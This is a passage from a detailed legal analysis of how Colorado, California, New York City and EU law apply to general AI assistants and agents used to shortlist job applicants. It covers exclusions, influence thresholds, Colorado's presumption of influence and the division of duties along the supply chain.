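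At the other extreme, "a person" could include the recruiter. But anyone who asks for a shortlist to choose applicants intends to use the answer in a consequential decision. If that intention ended the exclusion, the exclusion would almost never apply where it could matter. Colorado would have repeated the mistake of the 2024 act, and courts generally try to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect.

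A reading between these two looks best. An employer configures an assistant by setting it up for hiring, for example by writing standing instructions for rating applicants or connecting it to applicant files. The legal meaning of "person" ordinarily includes companies, so the employer's own configuration should end the exclusion. A single prompt from a recruiter is harder to call configuration. The exclusion would then still cover occasional use that neither the supplier nor the employer had arranged. The word "intended" weakens this reading, because a recruiter intends even an occasional use.

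The attorney general can clarify the act through rules. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), has a list of defined terms that refers to the act for the meaning of ADMT and does not explain "a person" or "configured". One example in the draft is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models and sells it for use in consequential decisions, so the department clearly does not consider language models entirely outside the act.

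### What the acceptable use policy must prohibit

Many existing policies may not meet the act's second condition. According to xAI's April complaint, its consumer terms prohibited "high-stakes automated decisions" about matters such as credit, employment, housing and insurance. The act requires a broader prohibition, on using generated content in a consequential decision, even if a human makes that decision. A recruiter who reads ten recommended files and chooses whom to interview could plausibly say the decision was not automated, and so could comply with those terms while doing what the act requires the policy to prohibit.

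xAI's terms for business customers did not expressly prohibit high-stakes automated decisions at all, so on that description its business products would not qualify for the exclusion. The complaint could also cause xAI trouble on the question of purpose. To show that the old act covered it, the company told a court that HR professionals can screen résumés with Grok and that its business products assist decisions in "vital areas". Under the new act, an opponent could quote those statements as evidence of what xAI intends Grok for. xAI could answer that it was describing what customers do, not what it advertises.

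A developer can fix its policy by rewriting a sentence. The exclusion does not require the developer to look for violations, close violators' accounts or train the model to refuse. The act also does not specify who must write the policy. An employer might claim that its own staff rules meet the condition, although that would be hard to defend if it had set up the assistant for hiring.

### The recruiter's shortlist in Colorado

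The recruiter's request for the best ten applicants produces ADMT output unless an exclusion applies. The act protects job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone whom a business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity there, so some of the 200 applicants could have rights under it even if they live in another state.

The first example is the public assistant, with the invented terms from the EU discussion. If the developer offers "help with any task at work" and has no policy about hiring, the assistant fails the policy condition and the chat exclusion does not apply. The employer is then using ADMT, however a court reads "a person". In the EU, the same terms lead to a dispute about whether the assistant was high-risk when it went on sale.

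If the policy prohibits use in employment and other consequential decisions but the website still advertises help with any task, the case depends on whether that slogan markets the assistant for choosing applicants. A court could reasonably decide either way, because the slogan includes hiring if taken literally but does not promote hiring in particular.

The remaining set of terms excludes hiring and the other regulated uses throughout the developer's materials, from the website to the contract. On the developer's reading of "a person", the act does not cover the assistant. The result is less certain if "a person" includes the employer. An employer that had prepared the assistant for screening would lose the exclusion. This recruiter, however, used an ordinary subscription and typed one request, and the act's wording is least clear about that case.

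The hiring product that an integrator built is much easier to classify, because the integrator advertises it for shortlisting and plainly counts as a person. The chat exclusion therefore does not apply to the product, even if the underlying model's developer has a strict policy.

An employer that sets up an agent to draw up the shortlist and send the rejections has configured it for a consequential decision, because the agent chooses whom to reject. Sending the emails alone would not count, since the act treats the "communication of decisions" as routine.

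### The suit after the repeal

xAI's suit and the pause in enforcement continued after Polis signed the 2026 act. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), the magistrate judge's ruling of 27 April, prohibited the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement enacted in the 2026 legislative session, which includes the 2026 act. The order also bars investigations, and it covers any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues.

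Chung's order pauses enforcement of the new act but does not change its start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives that date as 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it. Employers' duties apply to decisions made from that day, although the attorney general, who alone can enforce them, cannot yet act on violations. The order's wording is not limited to xAI, so it appears to protect every company. This protection depends on when the violation occurs, so if an employer breaks the act in January and the court rules in March, the attorney general could not pursue the January violation even after the pause ended. Existing discrimination law applies throughout.

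xAI has not yet had to file its request. The order gives it 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces it. Someone could read this as 28 days after the adoption of the replacement legislation, which would have put the deadline in June. The more natural reading is that the period starts when the attorney general adopts final rules for the new act. The court's docket fits this, since by 16 November it showed neither a request for an injunction nor any sign that xAI had missed a deadline.

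Colorado's attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. According to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, it filed its draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. It appears not to have adopted final rules by early December. If it adopted them on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file, and the pause would last until at least two weeks after the court's ruling.

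Legislators had postponed the 2024 act's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, but most of the 2026 act, including the part that repeals the old one, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the two acts left the old duties in force for the second half of 2026. This had little practical effect, because only the attorney general could enforce the old act and Chung's order prohibited that.

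xAI will need different arguments against the new act. The 2026 text contains neither a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the exemption for diversity, which were the main targets of the equal protection claim and much of the free speech claim. xAI could still object to compulsory disclosures or to the act's effects outside Colorado. It would also have to show again that the law covers it, which is harder now that a developer's disclosure duties depend on the use for which someone marketed or configured the product. Chung's order allows xAI to amend its complaint.

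The Trump administration still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in a July proposal against state AI laws, two months after Polis signed the repeal of the old act (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Broader definitions in other states

Illinois, California and Texas have no exclusion like Colorado's for chat tools. Illinois's HB 3773 amended the state's civil rights law, and California's regulations interpret its law against employment discrimination. Texas passed HB 149 after legislators dropped HB 1709, a broader bill that might have required an assessment for using AI to draft a job description.

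| Law and start date | Technology named | Generative AI | Fields | Exclusion for general tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773, 1 January 2026 | AI: a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs | Included by name | Employment | None |
| California employment regulations, 1 October 2025 | Automated-decision system: a computational process that makes or facilitates a decision about an employment benefit | Not named in that definition, but broad enough to include it | Employment | Word processors, spreadsheets and similar software, if they do not make the decision |
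| Texas HB 149, 1 January 2026 | AI system: a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs | Not named, but outputs include "content" | Not limited to listed fields | None |

In Illinois, a chat assistant that a recruiter uses to shortlist applicants counts as AI, and choosing applicants is part of hiring. The employer cannot use the developer's acceptable use policy to argue that the assistant is outside the definition. California's definition also covers the assistant because a shortlist facilitates a human decision about who gets a job. An employer there could plausibly compare the assistant to a word processor if it only drafted rejection letters, but not if it chose which applicants to reject.

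The Texas definition is just as broad, but it matters less because the act prohibits particular purposes. For example, it bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A recruiter who uses an AI assistant only to find the ten best applicants has no such intent, even if the assistant's choices disadvantage one group. California's separate privacy rules and New York City's hiring law limit which tools are covered based on how far a tool's output replaces human judgement.

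Connecticut's 2026 law, the CART Act, began to impose duties on 1 October. One requires employers that must give official notice of mass layoffs to disclose in that notice whether the layoffs involved AI, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. That duty would not apply to the recruiter's shortlist, because it concerns people losing jobs they already have.

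## How much influence an output must have

A tool can meet a law's definition and still fall outside the law's duties if its output has too little effect on the decision. Legislators and courts have set very different thresholds. California's privacy rules apply only when a tool replaces or nearly replaces the human decision-maker. Colorado requires only that the output be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

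| Rule | What brings a tool within it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules | The output replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules them | In force, and enforced since July 2023 |
| GDPR Article 22, after the *SCHUFA* ruling | The decision is solely automated, or the decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score | In force |
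| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system materially influences decisions or profiles people | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 act | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement paused |

The tests in the table run roughly from narrow to wide, but they don't all measure the same thing. California's test depends on what the human reviewer did, and New York's depends on how much weight each factor had. The AI Act's exemption depends on how the developer designed the system, regardless of what happened in a particular decision.

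### California's test of human involvement

Under California's rules, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls this a relatively high bar and explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who understands the output well enough to use it, weighs it alongside whatever else bears on the decision, and has the power to decide differently as a result.

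This test depends on whether a person was involved in the decision, not on how much the output influenced it. Suppose an AI assistant gives a recruiter a shortlist of ten applicants. A recruiter who accepts the list without reading anything else has not been involved, even if all ten were good choices. But if the recruiter reads every application first, they have been involved and the rules don't apply, even if they follow the assistant's recommendation every time and would have chosen differently without it.

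The rules also apply only to businesses that California's privacy law covers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law covers a business that has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small employer could therefore let an assistant make all its hiring decisions and not be subject to the privacy rules. California's employment regulations already cover tools that merely facilitate a hiring decision, so they can apply to a large employer's shortlist even when the privacy rules don't.

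### New York City's comparison of weights

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in its rules. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. The tool must also produce "simplified output", such as a score, classification, recommendation or ranking.

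Suppose an employer gives an automated score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%. The score outweighs each of the others, so the employer needs a bias audit. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it no longer needs the audit, although the score still counts for a third of the result. Colorado's approach is broader. In its August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law gave an example in which an automated score had the same weight as interviewers' scores, and assumed that the employer would owe a rejected applicant a disclosure about it.

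Few employers in New York have published anything under the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices that an employer with a covered tool must post. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). These figures do not show that the rest broke the law, because an employer decides for itself whether its tool has enough influence to be covered and doesn't have to publish that decision. An employer's website therefore doesn't reveal whether the employer has no such tool, has one below the threshold or is ignoring the law, which is the problem the paper is named after.

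The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% did not reach the right place. Applicants who have received no notice are also unlikely to know they have something to complain about.

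The audit suggests that weak enforcement explains part of the lack of disclosure Wright and colleagues found. But the auditors could identify only potential violations, because they too didn't know how much weight each employer gave its tool.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows such decisions in some cases, for example with explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention. Read alone, "solely" would exclude from this right any decision that a bank employee signed after looking at the file.

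The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article more broadly in *SCHUFA* (7 December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts, and a lender refused her a loan. The agency had only supplied the score, so the court had to determine whether it had made a decision at all. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation of the score from the lender, and the agency could have said that it had made no decision.

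The ruling concerned a probability, and the court did not define "draws strongly". An employer could argue that a list of ten names with a few sentences about each is different from a probability. This argument seems weak when the list determines who is rejected, because those applicants have the same difficulty finding anyone who can explain the result. It is stronger if the recruiter also reads other applications and sometimes invites people the assistant left out.

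In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would not by itself undo the ruling.

### The AI Act's exemption and its exception

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems with a listed use, such as recruitment, from the high-risk category. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and must be intended for one of four limited roles:

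- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed
- detecting patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its role. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, reliability or economic situation. Ranking job applicants by their CVs clearly fits this definition. The exemption is therefore mostly useful for tools that process documents without evaluating the people they describe, such as a program that sorts applications by the post number on the form.

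This makes the EU's threshold very low for hiring tools. A product that ranks applicants stays high-risk even if every recruiter who buys it ignores the ranking. Colorado's act uses almost the same phrase about material influence, but it would impose no duties for a decision in which the recruiter ignored the ranking.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's act lists constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying among the ways an output can affect an outcome. It also lets the attorney general clarify the threshold with presumptions and examples. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a "de minimis" factor, meaning one too small to count.

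Under the first version, a factor was too small to count only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, and it could still count when other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor had to be substantial to count, and it might fail that test if other independent information played a significantly larger role. If a hiring manager gave an automated score 20% of the weight and an interview 80%, the score would probably count under the first version but perhaps not under the second. Businesses would find it easier to argue under the second version that a tool was outside the act, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the department chose the second version for its revised draft of 6 October.

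The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Rule 6.2, as quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". If a recruiter looked at a match score before or while deciding, the employer has to show that the score did not materially influence the decision.

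An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. Relevant evidence includes the following:

- The person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- The person had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so.
- The person had the authority to carry out a separate review and the expertise to understand the material.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

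Rule 6.3 applies this to a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the first person on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the employer has no rebuttal. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which warns employers that "a human made the final call" is not enough on its own.

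The time requirement could matter most in ordinary hiring. Reading 200 applications at three minutes each takes ten hours. If the recruiter's calendar shows that the review took one hour, a signed statement that a human considered every application would not be very convincing.

According to Staney, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final on 3 December. They are due to take effect with the act on 1 January 2027, though the court order in xAI's case still blocks enforcement. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final under that order, xAI has until 17 December to ask for an injunction. The presumption determines only whether the act's duties apply, so an employer's failure to rebut it does not mean that it has discriminated against anyone.

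### Whether agreement shows influence

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objected to the presumption throughout the rulemaking. Before the first draft, its *Colorado ADMT Comments* asked the state to confirm that a reviewer who exercises independent judgement does not trigger the act, even if they often agree with the tool. The Chamber wanted the test to be whether the reviewer has the practical ability and authority to override the tool, regardless of how often they do.

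The October draft presumed influence if the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argued that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained recruiter and an accurate tool will often reach the same conclusion independently, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The act itself requires the output to affect the outcome. Crenshaw added that employers would have less reason to pay for human review if the act still applied to them. It also asked the department to exclude tools that only apply cut-offs a human has set in advance.

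A hypothetical example shows that the objection is partly right. Without a tool, a recruiter accepts or rejects 100 applicants, and 80 of the decisions match what the tool would have recommended. When the recruiter can see the tool's recommendations, 90 match. Agreement is 90%, but the tool changed only ten decisions. The employer cannot tell which ten, because it has no record of what the recruiter would have decided alone.

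The applicant knows even less, and usually sees only the rejection. This is the best argument for putting the burden on the employer, which can keep records and organise the review to make them informative. The August notice gave a good example under its first version, in which the decision-maker records an independent judgement before seeing the output. This almost completely separates agreement with the output from influence by it. It takes little time for one hire, but doing it for 200 applicants removes most of the time saved.

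In comments on the October draft, three consumer groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called the rules a positive step but said that deployers could use several provisions to evade their responsibilities to Coloradans. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams told the hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The rebuttal is open to this criticism because an employer controls nearly all the evidence about its own review and can easily produce a form stating that the recruiter considered other information, even if the recruiter did not.

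The adopted wording that Staney quotes does not mention consistency as a condition of the presumption, and it lets employers use inconsistency as part of their evidence against the presumption. If the attorney general did drop the condition, the Chamber got the phrase it disliked removed but ended up with a wider presumption. Seeing a recommendation would now be enough to trigger the presumption, even if the recruiter decided against the recommendation.

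In *SCHUFA*, the finding that lenders refused nearly everyone with a low score mattered to the outcome, although a careful lender might have refused many of the same people without the score. Agreement between a tool's output and many decisions is better evidence of influence than agreement in a single case, but the decisions may match the output because the tool is accurate, not because it influenced them.

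### How far people follow biased advice

Researchers can test whether advice changes a decision by giving the same choice to people with and without the advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations. They controlled the quality of the CVs and used names and affinity groups to indicate whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI model that favoured one racial group.

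Participants chose candidates from the different racial groups at equal rates when they had no advice or when the advice had no racial preference. When the simulated model's recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed the bias in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status.

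The researchers set the model's bias themselves, and no participant was filling a real vacancy, so the 90% is not an estimate for working recruiters. The comparison with the group that received no advice is still strong evidence that the advice caused the shift. This finding raises a problem for both California's test and Colorado's rebuttal, because the participants had the CVs and were free to disagree with the recommendations. An employer whose recruiters behaved the same way could have good evidence of human involvement while a biased model was changing whom they chose.

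More accurate tools may make the problem worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the algorithm's recommendations. Recruiters with the better algorithm assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each CV and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. The explanation is that people stop checking a tool that is usually right. It doesn't depend on the kind of software, so it could also apply to language models, which the study didn't test.

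A recruiter may have all the time and authority mentioned in Colorado's reasonable-time requirement but stop using them after months of working with a good AI assistant.

### When the output is prose

Most of these tests are easiest to apply to a scoring model, because an employer can state how much weight a score had, compare the score with the result and show what else the recruiter looked at. Each of these steps is harder with a summary written by a language model.

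Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant for half a page on each applicant and reads the summaries instead of the applications. One applicant ran a team of six for four years and then took two years off. The assistant could begin with the team and mention the gap at the end, or begin with the gap and describe the earlier job as "some supervisory experience". Both versions are arguably accurate, and neither contains a score, a ranking or a recommendation, but the second makes the applicant less likely to get an interview. Leaving the team out could have an even larger effect, since a recruiter who never opens the application cannot notice the omission.

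New York's comparison of weights doesn't work for a summary, because the recruiter learns about the other criteria, such as experience and qualifications, from the summary itself. A summary probably isn't a simplified output either, unless it sorts candidates into groups or recommends some of them. The tool can therefore fall outside Local Law 144 even when it determines everything the recruiter knows about the candidates.

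California's test may cover more than its wording first suggests. The recruiter who reads only summaries has made every decision personally, but has arguably not analysed "any other relevant information", since the applications themselves are relevant. If so, a process could count as having no human involvement even though a human chooses all the interviewees. A business would reply that the summaries already contain the relevant information, but the regulator has good reason to doubt this when nobody compared the summaries with the applications.

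Colorado's drafters dealt with prose more directly. Both versions in the August notice extended the presumption to any "other inference", defined as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" by the tool. Under that definition, the act could apply to an output that says "some supervisory experience", which is a characterisation, but not to one that states only that the applicant managed six people for four years. However, an employer would first try to use the act's exclusion for tools used solely to summarise.

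To make the rebuttal, an employer must show that the recruiter reviewed substantial information other than the output. But an AI summary of the CV, AI notes from a phone interview and an AI digest of the references may all come from the same model and contain the same mistake about the applicant. The recruiter would need to have seen at least some of the original material for the review to be independent.

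### The 190 unread applications

In the original example, the assistant names ten of 200 applicants, and the recruiter reads those ten applications and rejects the rest unread. The recruiter exercises judgement about the ten, but no human considers anything except the list before the other 190 are rejected.

The table compares this with two other ways of working. It assumes that each law covers the employer and the tool, and that hiring is part of the tool's intended purpose under the AI Act.

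| Rule | Ten names, 190 applications unread | All 200 ranked, and every application read | Summaries read in place of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules | Covered for the 190 | Not covered if the review is genuine | Unclear |
| Local Law 144 | Covered | Covered if the ranking outweighs every other factor or overrules them | Probably not covered |
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably covered | Covered if the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking | Probably not covered |
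| AI Act, Article 6(3) | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt only if the summaries don't evaluate people |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Covered | Presumed covered, with a good chance of rebuttal | Depends on whether the summaries contain inferences |

The entries in the first column are nearly all the same. The assistant's answer meets even California's test, the narrowest, for the 190 applicants, because the recruiter did not analyse their applications. To dispute this, an employer would have to argue that the relevant decision was the choice of ten interviewees, in which a human took part. But each of the 190 lost a chance at the job solely because of the assistant's answer.

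An employer in Colorado might also argue that a list of ten names is not an output about anyone left off it. The rule refers to a recommendation about a person, which could support this argument if taken literally. That result would be strange, because the list classifies all 200 as worth reading or not, and the act expressly includes outputs that constrain a decision. The presumption in the August notice also covered outputs used to screen what the decision-maker sees.

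If an agent draws up the list and sends the rejections itself, nobody at the company reviews the output before the decision, so the presumption, as quoted from the adopted rule, would not apply. This does not help the employer, because the agent's output is the decision, and the attorney general would not need the presumption to show that the output affected the outcome.

The laws differ in the other two columns, where a human has read something about everyone. An employer's records and the experiments on how people use advice also matter most in those cases.

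### Human review after a rejection

Colorado and California also provide for human review after a decision, which is separate from the human involvement that can keep a tool outside the rules. In Colorado, the reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the decision. According to Staney, the adopted rules give an employer 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, and AI "may not assist" in it. The Chamber had objected that the October draft was more prescriptive about reviewers than the act, which Crenshaw reads as requiring only training and authority.

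If all 190 rejected applicants had rights under the act and asked for a review, someone would have to read the 190 applications that the assistant had saved the recruiter from reading. The act limits the duty to what is commercially reasonable, so an employer with thousands of requests might be able to refuse some. A review may also come too late to help if the employer has already filled the post.

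California requires a business to let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools used in admission or hiring decisions solely to assess a person's ability to perform, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer with a tested scoring model could point to its test results, but one that asked a general assistant for the "best ten" would first have to explain what the assistant had assessed.

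## Who takes on the developer's duties along the supply chain

An employer may need information from other companies to explain what an assistant assessed. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, and an integrator knows what instructions its product adds. The employer knows only what it typed and what the assistant returned. In the EU, a single company is the "provider" of a high-risk system, and that role can pass from one company to another. Colorado can treat several companies as developers of the same tool, but they must give an employer documents only for certain uses.

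### Three ways to become a provider in the EU

Many companies are providers under the AI Act's ordinary definition, which covers whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name. An integrator with its own hiring product is a provider from the start, and so is a bank that builds a credit tool for its own staff.

Article 25 deals with companies that take over a system someone else has already put on the market. Such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

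1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. The companies may divide the duties differently by contract.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. The change must be one that the first provider did not plan for in its own assessment, and it must affect the system's compliance or alter its purpose.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

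A recruitment agency takes the first route if it sells another company's screening tool under its own brand. An employer may take the second if it retrains a purchased hiring tool on records of its past hires, unless the seller planned for customers to do that. A recruiter who uses a general-purpose AI assistant to choose applicants takes the third.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes, such as in manuals and advertisements, so it is unclear how an employer, who publishes neither, "modifies" that purpose. BSA, the software trade association, treats the customer's choice to use the system for hiring as the modification. An employer could argue that a single prompt is only misuse, which the Act defines separately, and that a new purpose requires something more lasting, such as standing instructions for rating applicants. If the employer were right and the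 developer had properly excluded hiring, nobody would have the provider's duties for the resulting shortlist.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published its separate guidelines on Article 25. The article starts to apply to hiring and credit on 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

### What the first provider still owes

When the role of provider passes to another party, the first provider is no longer the provider of that system, but under Article 25(2) it must still cooperate closely with the new provider. It must supply the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help, especially with the conformity assessment, in which a provider checks and documents that its system meets the Act's requirements.

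The first provider doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

An employer would need a risk management process, technical documentation and evidence of accuracy for an assistant whose inner workings it has never seen, and it could not require the developer to help. Few employers could meet these requirements, so in practice the developer's exclusion would work as a ban on the use, and the employer would be responsible for any breach.

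That division of work is defensible because a developer that declined to offer its model for hiring should not have to prepare the paperwork for that use. But it does little for rejected applicants if the employer uses the model for hiring anyway.

A developer that never mentions hiring keeps some duties whether the Commission or BSA is right about paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines. If the Commission is right, the developer may already be the provider. If BSA is right, the employer becomes the provider, but the developer must still cooperate because it has not clearly ruled out use in hiring.

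### Documents for companies that build on a model

Integrators have a separate right to information. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. This duty began on 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

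The documents must give the integrator a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable the integrator to meet its own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer may protect its trade secrets.

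The list does not include tests of how the model ranks job applicants. An integrator has to run those tests itself, which makes sense because the results depend partly on the instructions and data its product adds.

Article 53 does not exempt developers that exclude high-risk uses, so a model developer cannot withhold the documents just because its policy forbids using the model for hiring. But the right to those documents belongs to companies that integrate the model, so an employer whose recruiter pastes applications into a finished chat assistant would struggle to claim it.

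Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Developers of freely licensed open models don't have to provide the Article 53 documents unless the model is in the Act's most powerful class, those with "systemic risk". But the exemption from written agreements for open-source components expressly excludes general-purpose models, so an integrator that downloaded such a model may have nobody to sign the agreement with.

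### When fine-tuning makes a new model

A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model changes the model itself, so it might also owe the duties of a model developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the bank becomes the provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

For a given model, the computing power used in training grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the bank would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A bank with 100 million tokens of loan files would use one fifty-thousandth of that.

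Developers do not always publish how much computing they used to train a model. If the bank can't find or estimate that figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others. Even if the bank's modification exceeded the threshold, its duties as a model provider would cover only that modification.

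Ordinary fine-tuning therefore stays far below the threshold. The bank still has the provider's duties for the credit tool because it built the tool and uses it under its own name.

### Who counts as a developer in Colorado

Under Colorado's law, a company that does business in the state is a developer if it makes a covered ADMT or offers one commercially. It is also a developer if it makes a component that is designed, marketed or contracted to be part of a covered ADMT, or if it intentionally and substantially modifies an ADMT so that it becomes covered. An intentional and substantial modification is a deliberate change that materially alters the tool's intended, advertised, configured or contracted use.

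An integrator that sells a hiring product belongs to the first group. The company that supplies the product's language model belongs to the second only if it intended or marketed the model for such products. Advertising a model "for building anything" raises the same difficulty as promising help with any task.

The act then removes some companies from the definition:

- **Lack of knowledge.** A component maker is not a developer if another company built the component into a covered ADMT without the maker's "actual knowledge".
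- **Repurposing.** An earlier developer drops out if an unaffiliated company modifies the tool in a way that changes its intended or contracted use.
- **Internal use.** A company that develops and uses an ADMT for its own purposes is not a developer if it doesn't make the system available to others for consequential decisions.

Actual knowledge normally means that a company really knew, not that it should have known. A developer that sells access to its model automatically to thousands of businesses could often say that it did not know what a particular customer was building, so the exception gives developers a reason not to ask. A claim of ignorance would be less convincing if the integrator's contract mentioned hiring, or if the developer's website presented the integrator's product as a success story.

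The exception for repurposing resembles the EU's rule in Article 25, under which the first provider no longer counts as the provider once another company changes the system. Unlike Article 25, the exception doesn't require the original developer to cooperate with the company that made the change.

Because of the exception for internal use, an employer that adapts a general assistant for its own hiring remains a deployer in Colorado, whereas in the EU it could become the provider. If Colorado's law also no longer treats the assistant's original developer as a developer, the tool has a deployer but no developer.

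### What Colorado's developers must document

From 1 January 2027, a developer must give deployers of its covered ADMT a statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, the tool's known limitations, and instructions for using and monitoring the tool and reviewing its outputs. It must also supply the information a deployer reasonably needs for its own disclosures, and tell the deployer if it withholds any.

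A developer must also report material updates, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings that are likely to affect relevant outputs. Public release notes are enough if the developer directly notifies each deployer.

Under all these duties, the developer owes documents only for a use in which the tool was "marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold, or licensed" to materially influence a consequential decision. If the developer learns about a use later, the duties apply only if that use fits the intended and contracted ones. A developer that discovers an employer breaking the developer's terms therefore owes that employer no documents.

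The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would require a developer's documentation to name the types of consequential decision its tool is and is not intended for. The developer's instructions should also help a deployer work out, as appropriate, the reasoning and main factors behind a particular output. A developer could withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information. It would have to cite its legal authority for doing so and, where it relied on trade secrets, find a way to meet the requirement without revealing them.

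### Passing documents down the chain

The act does not mention a company in the middle of the supply chain. The August draft added one, the "midstream developer", which builds a covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to another developer or a deployer. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, the aim was for documentation to pass between the parties and for each to understand its duties.

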